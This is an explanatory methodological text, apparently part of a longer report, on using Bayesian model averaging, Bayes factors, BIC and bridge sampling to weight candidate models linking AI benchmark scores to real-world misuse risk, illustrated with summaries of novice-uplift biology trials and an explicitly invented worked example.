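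Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices similar questions, with AI systems from the same period as the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with science and programming experience each did mostly one longer computing task. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Across eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that access made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

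Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence. About 27 would have if laboratory success had risen by the same factor as scores on the virology test.

Some of the benefit is lost before any laboratory work begins, because novices using AI systems did not match the systems' own performance. On a molecular biology test, the best AI system scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI averaged 25.3%. Uplift also depends on the resources available to people without AI. On one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that described the method, and the AI group did no better than the control group (53.4% against 58.2%). They accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others, but it suggests that a link model should specify which resources the comparison group can use.

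The study by Zhang and colleagues measures how well novices answer questions with AI help, so it can serve as outcome data for candidate models that predict this. For models about making a virus, it is still a benchmark result. Using it to weight those models would favour the ones that assume a strong link between evaluation scores and real-world risk, which the laboratory trial makes doubtful.

### Expert estimates as a substitute

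For many scenarios, expert estimates are the only numbers available, because nobody could ethically test the events. But a candidate that fits these estimates has only matched an opinion, which can be badly wrong. In the laboratory trial, the panel forecast a ratio of 2.25, and a reviewer who used that forecast as outcome data would have moved weight towards a doubling of success. The trial's results favoured "no uplift" over the panel's ratio by between 5 and 6 to 1. This is a good reason to keep expert estimates out of the outcome data, though one failed forecast does not make experts useless.

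Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also asked forecasters how laboratory results would relate to real-world risk. They predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Researchers cannot check that number with a trial. After respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. Because this agreement rests partly on the trial, a reviewer who treated the two as separate evidence would be counting data from the same 153 people twice.

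Some published risk scores use "likelihood" in a different sense from Bayes' theorem. McGregor and colleagues use it to mean a subjective rating of how probable a failure is. They start every failure at 1.0 and reduce the rating when a benchmark has safeguards. Such a rating cannot be used to calculate a marginal likelihood.

### Newer systems and more informative trials

The trial used AI systems from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relied on the trial by Hong and colleagues for its evidence on laboratory uplift. It also suggested that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

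To predict how much newer AI systems will help novices, we need to know why the tested systems helped so little. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. If so, better advice would change little, and the "bottleneck elsewhere" candidate is right. Wrong advice may also have held them back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations with the AI systems. They found that the systems often gave wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use, and that 2026 systems gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, uplift should be larger now. But this evidence is again about the quality of answers, and only another trial would show whether novices with the newer systems finish more of the work.

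Repeating the trial with newer systems would also help show the shape of the link, because a trial at one level of ability tests only one point on each curve. For example, this trial could not distinguish "no link" from a threshold above the level of mid-2025 systems. The result is also hard to match to a single score, because participants could switch freely between AI systems and OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through.

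A more informative design would assign AI systems with clearly different scores to separate groups. In an invented example, 20% of people succeed without AI. A gradual link might predict that 25% succeed with an older system and 35% with a newer one, while a threshold predicts 20% and 40%. If half the participants use each system and the organisers report only the combined result, both candidates predict 30%. Reporting the groups separately would let researchers tell the two candidates apart without recruiting more participants.

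## Computing the weights and the averaged risk

If a trial reports results separately for AI systems with different scores, a reviewer can compute the weights of simple candidate models with a pocket calculator. The example in this section, including the trial, is invented. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the reviewer wants to know how often criminals would succeed at a harmful task with a system that scores 0.9. The trial covered only weaker systems. Ten of the 40 teams using a system that scored 0.2 succeeded, as did 14 of another 40 teams using a system that scored 0.5.

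The reviewer has three candidates, with every number in them fixed in advance:

| Candidate | Chance of success | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 25% at every score | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gradual | 25% plus 0.25 times the score | 30% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Threshold | 25% below a score of 0.8, 75% from there up | 25% | 25% | 75% |

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes a similar comparison of three models, from a study of ozone pollution in Houston between 1974 and 1986. In the three models, the frequency of days with very high ozone stayed constant, fell gradually, or fell abruptly. Neither the gradual nor the abrupt model is a special case of the other, and Kass and Raftery knew of no classical significance test that could compare them, but a Bayes factor can.

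### Likelihoods, Bayes factors and weights

None of the three candidates contains an unknown quantity, so there is nothing to average over and the marginal likelihood is just the binomial probability of the results. For the flat link it is

$$p(y \mid \text{flat}) = \binom{40}{10}\,0.25^{10}\,0.75^{30} \times \binom{40}{14}\,0.25^{14}\,0.75^{26} \approx 0.0070$$

For the gradual link, the two 0.25s become 0.30 and 0.375, and the 0.75s become 0.70 and 0.625. The threshold link uses the same numbers as the flat link because both tested scores are below 0.8.

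| Candidate | 10 of 40 at score 0.2 | 14 of 40 at score 0.5 | Both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.0070 |
| Gradual | 0.113 | 0.124 | 0.0140 |
| Threshold | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.0070 |

The Bayes factor for gradual over flat is 1.99, from dividing the unrounded values of 0.0140 and 0.0070. The weaker system's results slightly favour the flat link, by 1.28 to 1, and the stronger system's results favour the gradual link, by 2.55 to 1. The Bayes factor between flat and threshold is exactly 1 and would still be 1 after ten thousand more attempts at these two scores.

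The reviewer now needs a model prior. *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (2022) describes equal probabilities as a common convention, so start with one-third each. Equal priors cancel from Bayes' theorem, and each weight is the candidate's marginal likelihood divided by the total:

$$w_{\text{flat}} = \frac{0.0070}{0.0070 + 0.0140 + 0.0070} = 0.25, \qquad w_{\text{gradual}} = 0.50, \qquad w_{\text{threshold}} = 0.25$$

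The averaged chance of success at a score of 0.9 is then

$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.50 \times 0.475 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.49$$

The reviewer averages the candidates' predicted success rates, not their parameters. Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues point out in *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (2017) that averaging a quantity across candidates assumes it means the same thing in each of them. The success rate at 0.9 means the same thing in every candidate, but the gradual link's slope has no counterpart in the threshold link.

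Before the trial, when each candidate had a weight of one-third, the average risk was 0.492. After the trial's eighty attempts it was 0.488, a change of less than half a percentage point. The results shifted weight to the gradual link, but that weight came equally from a candidate predicting 25% and one predicting 75%, so the effects of the two losses on the average almost cancelled.

### What the average hides

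The reviewer assigns a one-in-four chance to a success rate of 25%, an even chance to 47.5%, and a one-in-four chance to 75%. A reader who sees only the average, 49%, would probably imagine a rate near a half. The average is close to the gradual link's prediction of 47.5%, but it doesn't depend much on that link. If the reviewer dropped the gradual link and split the weight equally between the other two candidates, the average would be 50%.

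The variance shows how much the candidates disagree. If candidate $k$ has weight $w_k$ and predicts an outcome with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the averaged prediction, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2}_{\text{within candidates}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between candidates}}$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the reviewer knew which candidate to use. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) applies BMA to fast approximations of computationally intensive simulations. It describes the second term as structural disagreement and uses it to choose the inputs for the next simulation.

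The split depends on what the reviewer is predicting:

| Prediction at a score of 0.9 | Within | Between | Share that is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one attempt succeeds (0 or 1) | 0.218 | 0.031 | 13% |
| Share of 40 attempts that succeed | 0.005 | 0.031 | 85% |
| The underlying success rate | 0 | 0.031 | 100% |

For a single attempt, chance accounts for most of the variation in the outcome, and it hardly matters which candidate is right. Over forty attempts, most of that variation averages out, but the difference between the candidates' rates stays the same. The underlying rate has no within-candidate variance here, because each candidate specifies a single value for it. According to *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024), when the between-candidate term is large relative to the within-candidate term, the choice of candidate matters much more than the uncertainty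 inside each one. This is the relevant case for a regulator, who cares about many attempts rather than one.

The square root of 0.031 is about 0.18, so the reviewer could report the success rate as "49%, give or take 18 points". Even this is misleading, because it suggests a single peak at 49%. Printing all three predictions with their weights is simpler when there are only three candidates.

### Changing the model prior

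Suppose the reviewer finds a sudden jump from 25% to 75% implausible and gives the threshold link a prior of 5% and the other two 47.5% each. The marginal likelihoods stay the same. Multiplying them by the new priors and rescaling gives weights of 0.32 for flat, 0.64 for gradual and 0.03 for threshold, and the averaged risk falls from 0.49 to 0.41.

The next table repeats this for other priors on the threshold link, with the remainder always split equally between the other two.

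| Prior on threshold | Weight: flat | Weight: gradual | Weight: threshold | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 33.3% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

In every row except the first, the threshold link ends up with a somewhat lower weight than its prior, only because the gradual link fitted better. The trial doesn't change the odds between the threshold and flat links, so a reviewer who thought a threshold twice as likely as no link will still think so afterwards. Most of the spread in the last column therefore comes from the reviewer's prior opinion about these two links, which the trial could not test.

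Equal priors do not avoid the problem, because giving each model a third is also a judgment, and the share would have been a quarter if the reviewer had thought of a fourth model. *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging*, in the manual for the statistics package Stata, lists testing how sensitive results are to assumptions about the importance of different models as one of BMA's uses. That is probably its most valuable use here. If the reviewer publishes the table, a regulator can see that the estimate is about 40% for anyone who rules out a threshold and much higher for anyone who expects one. The regulator can then ask for arguments about thresholds, or for a trial with a system that scores above 0.8.

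### Changing the parameter prior

Fixing the gradual link's slope at 0.25 was generous to it, since nobody would know the slope so exactly. A more honest version treats the slope $\beta$ as unknown and gives it a parameter prior. Suppose the reviewer considers every slope from 0 to 0.75 equally probable. (A steeper one would put the success rate above 100% at a score of 1.) The marginal likelihood is now an average over all these slopes:

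$$p(y \mid \text{gradual}) = \frac{1}{0.75}\int_0^{0.75} p(y \mid \beta)\, d\beta$$

A computer can evaluate this by calculating the likelihood at a few dozen slopes and averaging. The next table gives the fit of some slopes, divided by the fit of the flat link.

| Slope | 0 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit relative to flat | 1 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.99 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

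The average over the whole range is 0.97, so the Bayes factor falls from about 2 to about 1. The best slope, 0.17, fits 2.35 times as well as the flat link, and no parameter prior could raise the Bayes factor above that. But slopes above roughly 0.36 fit worse than the flat link, and they make up just over half of the prior. If the reviewer had capped the slope at 0.5 instead of 0.75, the Bayes factor would have been 1.44.

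With equal model priors, the gradual link's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.33. Its prediction at a score of 0.9 also drops, from 47.5% to 43%, because the data lower the average slope to 0.20. The averaged risk, however, falls only from 0.49 to 0.48. A reviewer who judged this change only by the averaged risk would conclude that the parameter prior hardly matters, even though the gradual link has lost a third of its weight. The between-candidate variance of the success rate rises from 0.031 to 0.043. There is now also a within-candidate variance of 0.004, because the gradual link no longer predicts a single rate.

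The threshold link needs the same treatment, because its cut-off of 0.8 was just as arbitrary. If every cut-off between 0 and 1 is equally probable, half of them lie at 0.5 or below, and these predict a 75% success rate for the stronger tested system. The observed 35% practically rules them out. The remaining half fit exactly as well as the flat link, so the threshold link's marginal likelihood is half of the flat link's, and the two are no longer tied. This penalty seems fair, because the threshold link allowed for jumps at low scores and none appeared when the trial tested systems in that range.

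With the slope back at 0.25 and this free cut-off, the weights are 0.29 for the flat link, 0.57 for the gradual link and 0.14 for the threshold link. The threshold link's prediction at 0.9 also falls, to 65%, because the jump may come above 0.9. The averaged risk becomes 0.44.

### The Lindley–Bartlett problem

The penalty becomes much harder to defend when a prior is wide only because the reviewer did not know what to write. In the example the slope could not exceed 0.75, which limited the damage. A gradual link drawn as a straight line on the logit scale has no such limit. Suppose the reviewer starts that line at 25% success and gives its slope a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. For the same 80 attempts, the results are:

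| Standard deviation of the slope prior | Bayes factor, gradual over flat | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | no preference |
| 10 | 0.15 | about 7 to 1 for flat |
| 100 | 0.015 | about 67 to 1 for flat |

The data and the slope that fits them best are the same in each row. Once the prior is much wider than the range of slopes that fit, making it ten times wider divides the Bayes factor by ten, as in Yao and colleagues' example.

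Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox, or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys, Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett, though the names overlap in the literature. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, separates two versions. Take one normally distributed observation that lies $t$ standard deviations from the value that the simple hypothesis predicts. The alternative hypothesis has a normal prior centred on that same value, with a variance $v$ times that of the observation. The Bayes factor in favour of the simple hypothesis is

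$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+v}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{v\,t^2}{2(1+v)}\right)$$

As $v$ grows, the exponential never falls below $e^{-t^2/2}$, while the square root grows without limit. At $t = 1.96$, where a conventional test just rejects the simple hypothesis, $B_{01}$ is 0.54 if $v$ is 1 and about 15 if $v$ is 10,000. So a wide enough prior makes $B_{01}$ favor the simple hypothesis whatever the observation was. In Lindley's original version, the sample size grows instead of the prior's width. With 16,818 observations and a result still 1.96 standard errors from the hypothesized value, a Bayesian who began at even odds would be 95% sure of the simple hypothesis, even though the conventional test rejects it.

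Some statisticians treat this as a defect of Bayes factors, but Robert does not find it paradoxical. In his view, someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative implies should not choose it over a precise rival. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) traces the mistake to the common belief that a very spread-out prior expresses a lack of knowledge.

The logit example supports both. A standard deviation of 10 implies a one-in-three chance that a system scoring 0.5 either raises criminals' success rate from 25% to more than 98% or lowers it to below 0.3%. Such large effects are implausible, and the flat link wins by 7 to 1 mainly because the reviewer's prior made its rival predict them. For the same reason, an *improper* prior, one spread evenly over an infinite range, is unusable here. Its total probability is infinite, so the Bayes factor depends on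 an arbitrary constant.

*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) reviews several remedies, including raising the model prior of the candidate with the diffuse parameter prior. In the three-link example, doubling the prior on the version with a slope between 0 and 0.75 would restore its two-to-one lead over the flat link. But the reviewer would then have to defend a model prior chosen only to cancel the effect of the diffuse parameter prior.

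Another remedy is to use part of the data to narrow the parameter prior and compare the candidates on the rest. If the reviewer updates the slope prior on the 40 attempts at the lower score and then compares the candidates on the other 40, the Bayes factor is 1.66 in favour of the gradual link. If the reviewer swaps the two groups, it is 1.28 in favour of the flat link. With so little data, the favoured link depends on which group the reviewer uses to narrow the prior, and that choice is also arbitrary.

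For link models, it is better to choose the parameter prior by checking the success rates it implies. The reviewer draws slopes from the prior, converts each into a success rate at some familiar score, and asks whether an expert would accept that spread of rates. The reviewer must do this before anyone sees the outcome data. Kass and Raftery call it important and feasible to check how far conclusions depend on these priors, and a reviewer should report results under at least one narrower and one wider version of each prior.

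### The Bayesian information criterion

The quickest way to approximate a marginal likelihood appears to avoid parameter priors altogether. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, needs only the candidate's best fit to the data, $\hat L$, the number of unknown quantities it contains, $k$, and the number of observations, $n$:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat L, \qquad p(y \mid M) \approx e^{-\text{BIC}/2} = \frac{\hat L}{n^{k/2}}$$

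The BIC divides each model's maximum likelihood by $\sqrt{n}$ for each unknown parameter. Kass and Raftery describe it as a rough approximation to the logarithm of the Bayes factor that is easy to use and doesn't require evaluating priors.

For the gradual link with an unknown slope, the maximum likelihood is 2.35 times that of the flat link. The BIC approximation divides this ratio by the square root of the number of observations. With the 80 attempts as observations, the Bayes factor is 0.26, which favours the flat link by almost 4 to 1. The exact calculation, with slopes up to 0.75, gave 0.97. If the reviewer counted the two groups as the observations instead, the BIC would give 1.66 and favour the gradual link. The formula does not specify which count to use, and the right count is somewhere between 2 and 80 when teams differ in skill or share equipment.

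The BIC's penalty and the Lindley–Bartlett penalty are easily confused because both count against candidates with unknown quantities. The BIC's penalty depends on the number of unknowns and the amount of data, so it is the same for a slope that experts have pinned down to a narrow range and for one that could be anything. The Lindley–Bartlett penalty depends on how far the prior spreads beyond the values that fit the data. An extra unknown adds almost no penalty of this kind if its prior is narrow and covers those values.

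As data accumulate, the range of slopes that fit narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the likelihood averaged over a fixed prior falls below the likelihood at the best fit by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The BIC includes this factor but leaves out the constant that multiplies it, which depends on the width of the prior. More data do not remove that constant, but they make it less important relative to the growing difference in fit between the models, if there is one.

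A reviewer who uses the BIC is therefore using a parameter prior without having chosen it. This implied prior carries about as much information as a single observation. In the example, it is a normal distribution for the slope with a standard deviation of about 1.2, although no slope above 0.75 is possible. This is why the BIC penalizes the gradual link much more than the exact calculation does. Kass and Larry Wasserman showed in 1995 that the BIC's error in the log Bayes factor shrinks as the sample grows if the prior is a suitable normal distribution, but generally does not shrink with other priors.

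The approximation also relies on a likelihood with a single smooth peak, well away from any boundary. The threshold link with an unknown cut-off has no such peak, because every cut-off between 0.5 and 1 fits equally well. The BIC still divides this link's fit by 8.9, as it would for any other unknown, and gives a Bayes factor of 0.11 relative to the flat link, whereas the true value is 0.5. Kass and Raftery note the same irregularity in the abrupt-change version of the ozone example. Small samples, many unknowns and a best-fitting slope near zero also make the approximation less reliable, and outcome data on AI misuse are likely to have all three.

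For logistic candidates, a more careful shortcut is the approximation in *Approximate Bayes factors and accounting for model uncertainty in generalised linear models* (Raftery, 1996), which includes the parameter prior and needs only the output of standard regression software. Raftery also proposed a set of reference priors for testing how much the answer depends on the prior. The approximation suits the gradual link well, but like the BIC it assumes a smooth peak.

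### Bridge sampling and its failures

With up to about three unknown quantities, a reviewer can evaluate the likelihood over a fine grid, as this section did for the slope. Realistic candidate models soon have too many unknowns for a grid. If each of the 80 teams has its own skill level, the gradual link has more than 80 unknowns. Gronau and colleagues describe a four-parameter psychological model that has 128 parameters with 30 participants.

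The simplest alternative is to draw parameter values at random from the prior and average their likelihoods. Gronau and colleagues demonstrate this with a person who answers 2 of 10 true/false questions correctly, treating every success rate as equally probable in advance. The exact marginal likelihood is 1/11, or 0.0909, and 12 random draws give an estimate of 0.0945. The method becomes unstable when the prior is much wider than the region that fits the data. In the logit example with a standard deviation of 100, only about one draw in 70 would land where the likelihood is appreciable, so a few draws would determine the estimate.

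Bridge sampling uses two sets of draws. One comes from the posterior distribution, which standard software produces when it fits the candidate. The other comes from a *proposal* distribution $g$, usually a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the posterior, whose density the analyst can calculate exactly. The method rests on the identity

$$p(y \mid M) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\,p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,h(\theta)\,\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}\left[\,g(\theta)\,h(\theta)\,\right]}$$

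Here $\theta$ stands for all the unknown quantities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the draws named in its subscript. The bridge function $h$ sets how much each draw counts. The best choice of $h$ depends on the marginal likelihood itself, so the software starts from a guess, uses it in $h$ to calculate a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This choice of $h$ also limits how much any single draw can contribute, which simpler methods fail to do. The R package *bridgesampling* (2017) carries out this procedure on a candidate model fitted in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models.

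The accuracy of a bridge estimate depends on how much the posterior and the proposal overlap. A normal proposal may barely overlap a posterior that has many dimensions or an awkward shape, but the software still returns an estimate. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025) found in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics* that users can trust the standard error reported for the log marginal likelihood when it is below 0.3. The reported error can never exceed about 1.05, however inaccurate the estimate is. For one posterior they tested, it was about 1.0, while estimates from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 4.8. An error of 4.8 on the log scale changes a marginal likelihood by a factor of more than 100, which is enough to give nearly all the weight to the wrong model.

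An error of 0.3 may also be too large, even if the estimate of that error is trustworthy. If two candidates each have an error of 0.3, the log of their Bayes factor has an error of about 0.42, or a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A Bayes factor of 2, as in the three-link example, could easily be estimated as 1.3 or 3. When the evidence is this weak, the reviewer needs errors nearer 0.05, which usually requires many more draws.

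Micaletto (2026), in *Overlap, Not Moments*, offers a more direct check, which he calls the effective overlap. When the posterior and proposal overlap poorly, it is roughly the number of draws that the best possible classifier would get wrong when trying to tell posterior draws from proposal draws. The software can estimate this number with no extra computation, and Micaletto recommends distrusting any run where the estimate is below 10.

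Even a run that passes can be wrong if the posterior draws are bad. When a posterior has several separate peaks, the fitting software may visit them in the wrong proportions, and diagnostics based on variance do not detect this. Micaletto's calibration test caught such cases in his experiments, but he also proves that some errors of this kind cannot be detected from the output of the bridge calculation. Such errors can easily occur with a threshold link whose cut-off is unknown, because two different gaps between the tested scores may both be plausible locations for the jump. If the threshold model has few other unknowns, a grid takes longer to set up but is safer.

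## When all candidates are judged on the same data

In the invented trial, the flat, gradual and threshold links all had to predict the same 80 attempts. A reviewer may worry that their fits are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, and that model weights based on those fits must be misleading.

The candidates' fits move together because they are judged on the same data. If 20 of the 40 teams with the stronger AI system had succeeded instead of 14, the probability of the result would have fallen from 0.124 to 0.034 under the gradual link and from 0.049 to 0.0004 under the flat link. But the ratio between the two would have risen from 2.55 to about 87, which is much stronger evidence that the gradual link predicts better. Bayes' theorem compares the candidates' marginal likelihoods, and a fair comparison needs shared data. Independence would matter if the reviewer multiplied those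 likelihoods together, as one does with the results of separate trials.

### Why rivals need the same data

In Yao and colleagues' BMA formula, every candidate's marginal likelihood uses the same data $y$. If the reviewer tried to make the fits independent by scoring the flat link on the 40 attempts with the weaker system and the gradual link on the other 40, the flat link would assign its data a probability of 0.144 and the gradual link 0.124. The flat link would then lead slightly, although the gradual link leads by 2 to 1 when both are scored on all 80 attempts. The comparison is more misleading when the amounts of data differ. If the flat link predicted only the first 40 attempts and the gradual link all 80, the flat link would lead by about 10 to 1, mostly because it had less to predict.

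BMA also uses the data twice, to update the unknown slope inside the gradual link and to weight that link against its rivals. This isn't double counting, because the marginal likelihood scores each result before that result has influenced the slope. For example, in the version where the slope can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.75, the results at the lower score favour the flat link by 1.71 to 1. After those results update the slope, the gradual link predicts the results at the higher score 1.66 times as well as the flat link does. Dividing 1.66 by 1.71 gives 0.97, the same Bayes factor as the calculation on all 80 attempts at once.

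Fitting the slope to all 80 attempts and then scoring the fitted link on the same 80 would be real double counting. It would give a Bayes factor of about 1.8 in favour of the gradual link, and the reviewer would mistakenly see support for a slope.

Luck can still favour the wrong candidate, but there is a limit to how often it does so strongly. If the flat link is true, the average Bayes factor for a rival over all the results $y$ that could have occurred is

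$$\sum_y p(y \mid \text{flat})\,\frac{p(y \mid \text{rival})}{p(y \mid \text{flat})} = \sum_y p(y \mid \text{rival}) = 1$$

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 10 in at most one trial in ten. The cancellation works only because both candidates predict the same $y$. It also requires that the reviewer wrote the rival down before seeing the results and that $p(y \mid \text{flat})$ correctly describes how the results vary. Shared data can do real harm if either condition fails, if the list includes several versions of one candidate, or if the scores that all the candidates take as input contain an error.

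### Candidates written after the results

Suppose the reviewer sees that 25% of teams succeeded with the weaker system and 35% with the stronger one, and then adds a fourth candidate link. It predicts a 25% success rate for scores below 0.3 and 35% for scores of 0.3 or higher. This link fits the results 2.7 times as well as the flat link, and no link of any shape could fit them better. With equal priors, it gets a weight of 0.40, the highest of the four, and the averaged risk at a score of 0.9 falls from 0.49 to 0.43.

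If the reviewer had proposed a step like this before the trial, they would not have known where to put it or how high to make it. If every position between 0 and 1 and every new success rate between 25% and 100% were equally likely, the Bayes factor for the step over the flat link would be about 0.7. Choosing the step after seeing the results therefore made its Bayes factor almost four times as high as it should have been.

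Fresh data fix this, because the tailored link then has to predict results that nobody used to build it. But such data are hard to collect. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to produce nine completions of its core sequence. An easier remedy is to preregister the candidates by publishing the formulas and all the priors before the outcome data exist.

Preregistration cannot remove the influence of what its writers already know. Anyone who writes down link models for biological risk in late 2026 has probably read about that trial, and "bottleneck elsewhere" may look like an obvious candidate partly for that reason. Climate scientists have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, would consider a weighting method much better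 supported if researchers could set the weights with data up to 1990 and then predict 2020 correctly. This is rarely possible, because the people who build climate models have already used the data since 1990. The earlier records are also short or poor, and there is only one Earth to check the forecast against.

A strict rule against late candidates would also exclude good explanations that nobody thought of until they saw a surprising result. It seems better to admit such a candidate, label it as late, and publish the weights with and without it until another trial has results.

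### Observations that repeat one another

If the reviewer's spreadsheet contains every attempt in the trial five times, the Bayes factor for gradual over flat rises from 1.99 to 1.99 to the fifth power, or about 31. The gradual link's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.94, and the threshold link's falls from 0.25 to 0.03. The averaged risk hardly changes, from 0.49 to 0.48, because the effects of the other two links' lost weight again almost cancel. But the spread between candidates shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6, so a regulator would see almost the same estimate presented with far too much confidence.

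Evaluation data often contain observations that nearly duplicate one another. METR estimates AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Its suite has about 230 tasks, and each system typically attempts each task eight times, which makes roughly 1,800 attempts per system. But the tasks belong to only about 80 families of similar tasks, and a system that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Outcome data have the same structure when the same people repeat a task in a trial, or when several teams share a teacher. AI systems from one developer may also share training data and weaknesses, so a reviewer learns less from three versions of one system than from three unrelated systems.

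METR reduces the influence of large families of related tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate its uncertainty ranges, METR repeatedly samples families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The ranges therefore reflect the small number of families as well as the large number of attempts.

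For model weights, the equivalent remedy is a *hierarchical likelihood*, which adds a level between the candidate and the single attempt. The candidate predicts an average success rate, and each group has its own rate somewhere around that average. METR tried a version of this, the beta-binomial distribution, in which attempts by one AI system at one task share a success rate that varies around the curve's prediction $p$ with variance $0.1\,p(1-p)$. Any two attempts in the group then have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating the average rate, $n$ attempts with correlation $\rho$ are worth

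$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Eight attempts are worth 4.7 and forty are worth 8.2. However many attempts the evaluator adds to one group, the total never exceeds 10. To learn more, the evaluator needs more groups, such as other tasks or other AI systems.

Applying the same correlation to the teams in each half of the invented trial lowers the Bayes factor for gradual over flat from 1.99 to 1.3, and the gradual link's weight from 0.50 to 0.40. However, the reviewer has to know the correlation to use this remedy, and the weights depend on its value. The reviewer cannot estimate how much groups vary from a trial with only two groups, so the correlation has to come from earlier studies or a prior.

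Leave-one-group-out tests need no such figure. The analyst removes one group, fits each candidate to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the removed group. METR did this with several candidate curves relating task length to success. It removed whole families of similar tasks, because any left in the data would have revealed part of the answer. A curve with one slope for all AI systems predicted best. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each system, as its standard method does, may add noise that outweighs the benefit.

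The invented trial has only two groups to leave out, and they favour different links, as they did when the reviewer used one half of the data to narrow the slope prior, so the results give little basis for choosing between the links. The reviewer must also hold out groups that resemble the cases to be predicted. If the risk estimate is for next year's AI systems, the reviewer should hold out the newest generation of systems, because holding out a family of tasks is too easy a test.

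### Near-duplicate candidates

Suppose a colleague adds a second flat link to the list, identical to the first except for its name, and the reviewer gives all four candidates a prior of one quarter. The two copies together get a weight of 0.40, up from 0.25 for the single flat link. The averaged risk drops from 0.49 to 0.44, although there is no new evidence. With ten copies it would be 0.32.

Adding copies of a candidate model doesn't change the Bayes factors between the original candidates, so the problem comes entirely from the model prior. If every entry gets an equal prior, an argument gains probability each time someone adds it in another form. More outcome data will eventually outweigh this gain if the copied candidate predicts worse than its rivals, but not if it fits the data equally well.

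Yao and colleagues ran a test of this kind using data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. They gave the averaging methods eight candidates with the same standard deviation and means of 1 through 8. None is correct, but the candidate with mean 3 is the closest. They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added increasing numbers of copies of the candidate with mean 4. If the sample average is exactly 3.4, the data favor the mean-3 candidate over a single mean-4 candidate by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1, so five copies together outweigh it. Over 500 simulations, BMA shifted weight towards the copied candidate as copies were added, and its predictions got worse. Stacking, which chooses weights by how well the combination predicts held-out data, gave the same predictions throughout apart from numerical noise.

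Yao and colleagues do not conclude that BMA must fail here. They mention a repair from George's *Dilution Priors* (2010), which spreads prior probability evenly over neighbourhoods of similar models rather than over individual models. George's motivating example is a regression in which the outcome may depend on one distinctive variable, on any of several nearly identical ones, on both kinds or on neither. These are four real possibilities, and each should get a prior probability of one quarter. But with ten of the near-identical variables, there are 2,048 possible sets of predictors, so a prior that treats all sets equally gives the distinctive variable alone a probability of only 1 in 2,048.

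George outlines three ways to build such a prior, two of them designed for linear regression. The third works for any list of candidates. It measures the distance between every pair and makes each candidate's prior proportional to the sum of its distances to all the others. Three equally distant candidates get one third each. If the third candidate becomes identical to the second, the priors correctly change to one half for the first and one quarter for each of the other two.

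With four candidates, the correction is only partial. If the distance between the two flat links is 0 and all other distances are 1, the distance sums are 2 for each flat link and 3 for each of the others. The flat links then get a joint prior of 0.40, whereas a perfect correction would give them one third. The averaged risk is 0.47, between 0.44 with equal priors and the original 0.49.

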